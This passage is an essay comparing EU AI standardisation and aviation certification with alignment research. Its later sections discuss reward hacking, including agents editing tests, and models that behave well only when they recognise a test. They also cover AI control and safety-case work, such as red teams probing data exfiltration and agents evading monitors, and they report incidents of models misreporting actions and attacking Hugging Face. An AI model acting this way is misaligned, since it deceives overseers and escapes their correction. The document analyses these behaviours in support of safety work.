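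The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public cannot claim a right to see drafts on the ground that they are law. It adds that publishing drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. But by the time a standard counts as law, the committee has already made the choices that people might want to challenge.

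In a presentation published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says that only "professional" standards experts can afford to take part. ETUC can comment on drafts, but only national bodies vote, and it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34. It describes its right to give an opinion as nice to have but with "limited teeth". The Commission gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million.

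Academic work has looked more at the companies that will have to use the standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed people at 23 European organisations, including the French company Mistral, focusing on how start-ups and small firms are coping. The interviews help show who will find it easy to comply, but they can't establish who wrote the standards.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the affiliations of those involved would also help to show how much French industry has shaped the standards, since Thales and Airbus are large companies with an interest in the result.

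### One standard cited, and the duties delayed

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of already active experts finish the committee's six most delayed drafts, with a target of the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the plan also removed some of the steps before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. The plan shifts influence from countries without experts in the small group to those with them, but the group's membership is not public.

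The first result was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. It doesn't set how robust a lift camera has to be, and the framework that should deal with robustness was still a draft in 2026. Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but many of these are reports or other texts that will never give a presumption of conformity.

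The delay changed the law itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to leave time for the standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026):

| Type of high-risk system | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of products under EU product law, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

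Systems already in service by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a system can qualify as a safety component either because it has a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. Even software that adjusts a gas appliance to save fuel can therefore qualify, because a fault could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or a fire.

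EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the other standards meet the target and take as long to be cited, companies would have them in spring 2027, roughly eight months before the first deadline. If the Commission sent a standard back, companies would have much less time. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could publish guidance to fill gaps, and that it would reconsider writing its own "common specifications" if the finished standards proved inadequate.

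### Why aircraft mostly follow aviation law

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to toys, medical devices and radio equipment. For civil aviation, cars and railways, the Act mostly relies on existing sector laws to bring in AI requirements, so most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly to a runway camera. Those three sectors include much of what Airbus, Safran, Renault and Valeo sell, so several of Confiance.ai's founding companies have less at stake in JTC 21 than their interest in trustworthy AI would suggest.

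Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law. It requires the Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, human oversight and robustness, when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, amended the aviation law again.

"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the aviation rules have to deal with robustness but can define it through EASA's learning assurance instead of using the test in prEN 18229. The arrangement exists because an aircraft already needs approval from an aviation authority, and a second set of rules could require different tests of the same camera. Article 108 also doesn't refer to the AI Act's separate duty to have a quality management system, so the only harmonised standard cited so far covers a subject that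 the article leaves to aviation law.

EASA's proposed rules are the first attempt at this translation, and manufacturers expect to comply by using the draft standard ED-324. For a camera that helps land an airliner, the Airbus and Thales engineers who chair the ED-324 committee probably matter more than any French member of JTC 21.

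## What carries over between certification and alignment research?

The rules for aircraft and lifts are written for components with one job, whereas alignment research mostly concerns systems that have no single job. Alignment researchers try to make capable AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and to detect when they do not. They usually study large language models and the agents built from them, which plan, use software tools and take many steps without human intervention. Certification and alignment research developed largely separately, but since 2024 AI companies have borrowed the safety case from engineers, and the companies behind Confiance.ai have begun to want language models and agents.

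### Where the assumptions differ

| | Runway camera | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Find the runway's corners to within five pixels | Do what the user asks, without doing anything the user would object to |
| Operating conditions | Listed airports, light and weather | Any text, file or website it can reach |
| What stays fixed after approval | The weights, and so the answer to any given image | At most the weights, while memory, tools and plans change |
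| Typical failure | A box in the wrong place | Skilful work towards something nobody wanted |
| Behaviour in tests | Predicts service if the images are alike | May differ if the model recognises the test |

Nobody can write down exactly what makes a patch of pixels a runway, but anyone can check whether a runway detector has drawn its box in the right place. An AI agent's work is harder to judge. A user who asks for a program that passes its tests wants a working program, but the agent can also make the tests pass by editing them. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards something measurable, such as passed tests. Earning the reward in an unintended way is called reward hacking, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes it as common during reinforcement learning. A gap in the reward can teach an agent the wrong aim, whereas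 a gap in the runway detector's specification causes errors on some images.

The practice of specifying a system's operating conditions carries over in some cases. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents detect when they have left their operational design domain and switch to a safe fallback. This could work in a power grid control room, where engineers can list the permitted commands, but a general assistant has no such list. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, and although most are nonsense, nobody can sort the rest into categories.

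Freezing the weights also provides less assurance about an agent's behaviour, because each action changes its later inputs. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps, and some mistakes are irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This resembles how aviation regulators learn from problems in service, except that OpenAI acted as manufacturer, operator and certifying authority.

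The kind of failure is the difference that matters most for safety calculations. The camera and the radio guidance may both fail for a common reason, but neither tries to defeat the other. An agent pursuing the wrong aim might avoid its monitor because the monitor is in its way, so nobody can multiply their failure rates to find the chance that both fail. Researchers disagree about how far present models have lasting aims, but developers already see behaviour that worries them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking permission.

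### When a model recognises the test

Test results are useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. For a camera-based system, the prediction can fail by accident, for example because synthetic runways look different from real ones. It could also fail because a model that can distinguish a test from real use behaves well only during tests.

Suppose an agent misbehaves on 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99 out of 100 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in one test in 10,000, so there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will reveal no misbehaviour. The usual calculation would take 3,000 clean tests as support for a rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehaviour.

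Certifiers have already encountered products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had come across the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. Because people had written that software, investigators could look for the code responsible. A trained model can behave this way without anyone intending it, and there is no equivalent line of code to find.

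OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained models to reason about a written set of rules before acting, which reduced covert misbehaviour in tests from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats this as an implicit argument that risk has been reduced. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

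OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a rate above which they will not proceed. This is sensible, though a low measured rate could also mean that the model has stopped mentioning the test in its reasoning.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases have carried over more than any other method in this comparison. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument that an advanced system will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to cause one, other measures would stop it, it could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

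The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. One of its templates argues that a model lacks the skill to carry out serious cyberattacks. That kind of argument stops holding as models improve, so in 2025 Korbak and colleagues at the institute sketched a safety case for a model that might be both capable and untrustworthy. In their example, a developer uses an AI agent internally and fears that it will smuggle out secret data. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to do this, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The case rests on three claims: that the red team drew out the model's full abilities, that the safeguards work as well in use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test results.

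A runway camera's monitor is hard to test because natural errors take a long time to appear. Testing safeguards against an AI agent avoids this wait because a red team can produce 300 attacks on demand. If the safeguards stop them all, the miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. The argument fails if the real agent produces a better attack than the red team did.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think that alignment researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. A conventional safety case begins with a list of hazards and follows the system from design to retirement. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on a "deployment window", and much of the later work likewise argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The York group replies that aircraft engines are safe because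 of decisions made throughout their development, not because the test flights succeeded.

In their own example, the top-level claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer must show controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, that might mean examining the training data, training the model to refuse, and then adding safeguards for the requests that still get through.

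The York criticism is fair, but the engine comparison makes the remedy look easier than it is. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine, because engineers know which design decisions keep a turbine blade from breaking, while nobody knows which training decisions reliably produce an honest model.

Another idea, from British safety law, is that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may accept the remaining risk once the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues propose applying this principle to the risk of humanity ending, because the severity of that harm is effectively infinite, and multiplying it by even a negligible probability doesn't give a small risk. The principle doesn't settle who may accept such a risk on behalf of everyone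 else.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses part of the York criticism because its guidelines apply before the model is finished. The company wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment.

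卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and whoever leads the run is accountable for it in performance reviews.

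The written dissent improves on a list of completed checks and resembles the "remaining doubt" row in the runway camera's assurance case. But thezvi thinks that completing everything on OpenAI's list still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing risks and answering each one. An ODD has the same weakness, and a more capable system may find more of what its authors missed.

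OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access, a change that followed its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

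On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are supposed to complement its safety cases. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion of safeguards, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The assessors can publish criticism but do not hold the vetoes described in the guidelines, which belong to OpenAI's managers.

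### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more ambitious transfer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a proof, and they ask for three things:

1. A world model W, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification φ, which states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets φ in W.

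In its probabilistic form, the certificate shows that the chance of violating φ is at most some small number ε:

P(φ is violated | system, W) ≤ ε

Tools such as PyRAT prove properties of a network's outputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the proof to the effects of those outputs on the world. They also suggest ways to get guarantees when a network is too large to verify directly. A language model could, for instance, write a control program for a train together with a proof that the program never exceeds the speed limit. A small checker would verify the proof, so nobody would have to prove anything about the language model itself. Engineers likewise use the ACAS Xu network only where a proof succeeds.

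The best-known criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson points out that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the world model is right. For a train, most of that model comes from physics and the track layout. Proving that a machine never makes a dangerous DNA sequence would require a model of the human body good enough to predict the effect of any sequence, which biologists are far from having. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical for a more practical reason, since engineers have long disputed the value of formal methods even for modest software.

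Supporters can reply that a world model can be imperfect as long as it overestimates the dangers. That works for braking distances, but it doesn't obviously work for an agent that negotiates, writes code or advises a minister, because a model cautious enough to include every human reaction would rule out almost every action. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow physical functions, which certifiers already work on.

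### Conformal methods for language models

Conformal prediction keeps every answer whose score falls below a threshold, but a language model has no finite list of answers to check. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues therefore have the model generate answers until the set has a chosen probability of containing an acceptable one.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) removes claims instead of adding answers. It splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For calibration, people mark the false claims in a set of answers. If an answer's false claims score 0.4 and 0.7, it needs a cut-off of 0.7, because deleting every claim that scores 0.7 or lower leaves only true ones. With 99 calibration answers and a target error rate of 10%, the method takes the 90th smallest cut-off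 and applies it to new answers. At least 90% of the new answers should then contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto reached 80 to 90% of answers without false claims while keeping most of the original text.

An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee alone does not ensure usefulness. It also requires the calibration questions and the real ones to be exchangeable. That might be realistic for CSIA's chatbot about past flights, because engineers can collect typical questions and check the answers against records. It is unrealistic for a public assistant whose users look for ways to make it fail, and even less realistic for agents, because their actions influence what they face next. If a model can distinguish calibration from real use, the two are no longer exchangeable. The guarantee is about false statements, so it would not reveal an agent that pursued the wrong aim while making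 only true statements.

### Sparse autoencoders

Research on a model's internal concepts has gone back and forth between Toulouse and the AI laboratories. CRAFT, the DEEL team's method for finding concepts in image classifiers, approximates a network's activations by adding together a few patterns. Alignment researchers do nearly the same with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations a of a larger one:

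f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Df

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Each column of D is a concept, and f gives each concept's strength. The first part of the loss makes the sum of concepts resemble the original activations, and the second keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few concepts explain any one input. In 2023 Thomas Fel and colleagues from the DEEL team showed that CRAFT and several rival methods are versions of this problem, which mathematicians call dictionary learning.

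In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Some features responded to deception, flattery or bugs in code. If such features were reliable, an inspector could look for deception inside a model instead of relying on tests to reveal it. This would help with models that can detect when they are being tested.

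Sparse autoencoders are not yet reliable enough for a certifier to accept them as measuring instruments. Fel, by then at Harvard, and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that two autoencoders trained on the same data can find different concepts. The researchers' remedy forces each concept to be a blend of real data points, which makes the results more repeatable. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and they gave work on autoencoders lower priority.

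Ideas also flow back to Toulouse. Fanny Jourdan and colleagues adapted CRAFT to text in 2023. A group that includes Jourdan and Antonin Poché of IRT Saint Exupéry has since released Interpreto, a library for language models that offers attribution methods and concept extraction, including sparse autoencoders.

### What can certifiers use?

Planting a fault in a model and asking inspectors to find it can show how often they would notice one, a question heatmaps leave open. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed.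 Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an authority could run the same exercise with a runway detector trained to rely on approach lights. The result also supports giving certifiers more than the ability to query a supplier's closed component.

Red teams that play the part of an untrustworthy model would suit industrial agents too, and so would checks for reward hacking. CSIA's ship-routing system is trained by deep reinforcement learning. If its reward counted fuel and arrival time but measured distance from the coast only at fixed intervals, it might learn to sail too close to the coast between measurements and still have an excellent average score. Engineers would have to examine the highest-scoring routes by hand, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend for training environments.

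French industry has only begun work on trustworthy generative AI. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, Confiance.ai's final white paper, says that the programme did not address generative AI, though some of its results apply, including work on image generation and one case that used text. After the programme ended, ActuIA reported plans for research on generative AI for managing technical knowledge, on cooperation between people and machines, and on cybersecurity. CSIA, the four-year project that took on much of this research, doesn't appear to have published results yet. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, so methods that take four years to develop may arrive several model generations late.

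### What each side says the other lacks

Alignment researchers' main complaint is that certification starts with a product and a list of the ways it can fail, while the gravest risks may come from a general-purpose model that is not a component of any particular product. Some of these risks arise before a product exists, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A company could certify every component it sells and still lose control of a model in its own laboratory. Braunschweig and colleagues accepted a similar limit when they left common sense and causal reasoning out of Confiance.ai. Certifiers can rightly answer that they never promised to cover such risks, but that gives governments no reason to think the AI Act's product rules will deal with them.

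A complaint about alignment research is that it has no agreed pass mark. Aviation ties its failure limits to the severity of each failure. AI companies also define levels of dangerous capability, which Feakins and colleagues compare to the safety integrity levels used in industry, but only the industrial levels are based on common standards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that companies' numerical thresholds for catastrophe lacked rigorous justification, and that nothing adequately held developers to account for underestimating a model's risk. OpenAI and Apollo reduced covert misbehaviour to under 1% in tests designed to provoke it, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But a model that misbehaved on even 0.1% of a million daily tasks would do so 1,000 times a day, and there is no standard for deciding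 whether that is acceptable.

Alignment research also has no regulator comparable to EASA. In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* quotes Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, who particularly recommends aviation's practice of investigating accidents to prevent the next one rather than assign blame. Al-Refai and colleagues want a graded scheme for agents, based on aviation and car safety. They found the same gaps in power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, including a lack of standard tests and weak human oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. A body run by developers would resemble the committee that writes ED-324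 more than the authority that decides whether an aircraft may fly.

### INESIA

France has combined some of both traditions in INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which the government announced on 31 January 2025. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together existing specialists. The four members are Inria, LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a state unit that analyses digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence leads the institute, according to Indiplomacy.

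Two of the four, Inria and LNE, come from the certification side. Inria was a founding partner of Confiance.ai, and LNE worked on EASA's study of data quality and generalisation. LNE (2025) reports that it has been measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. On the safety side, France belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and took part in its 2025 joint exercise on testing agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks.

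INESIA therefore connects the people in certification and alignment research more clearly than it connects their methods. It has published neither a safety case for a frontier model nor a pass mark for an agent. Unlike EASA, which can keep an aircraft on the ground by refusing approval, INESIA has no power to approve the systems it evaluates, so a poor result would not by itself keep a model off the market.
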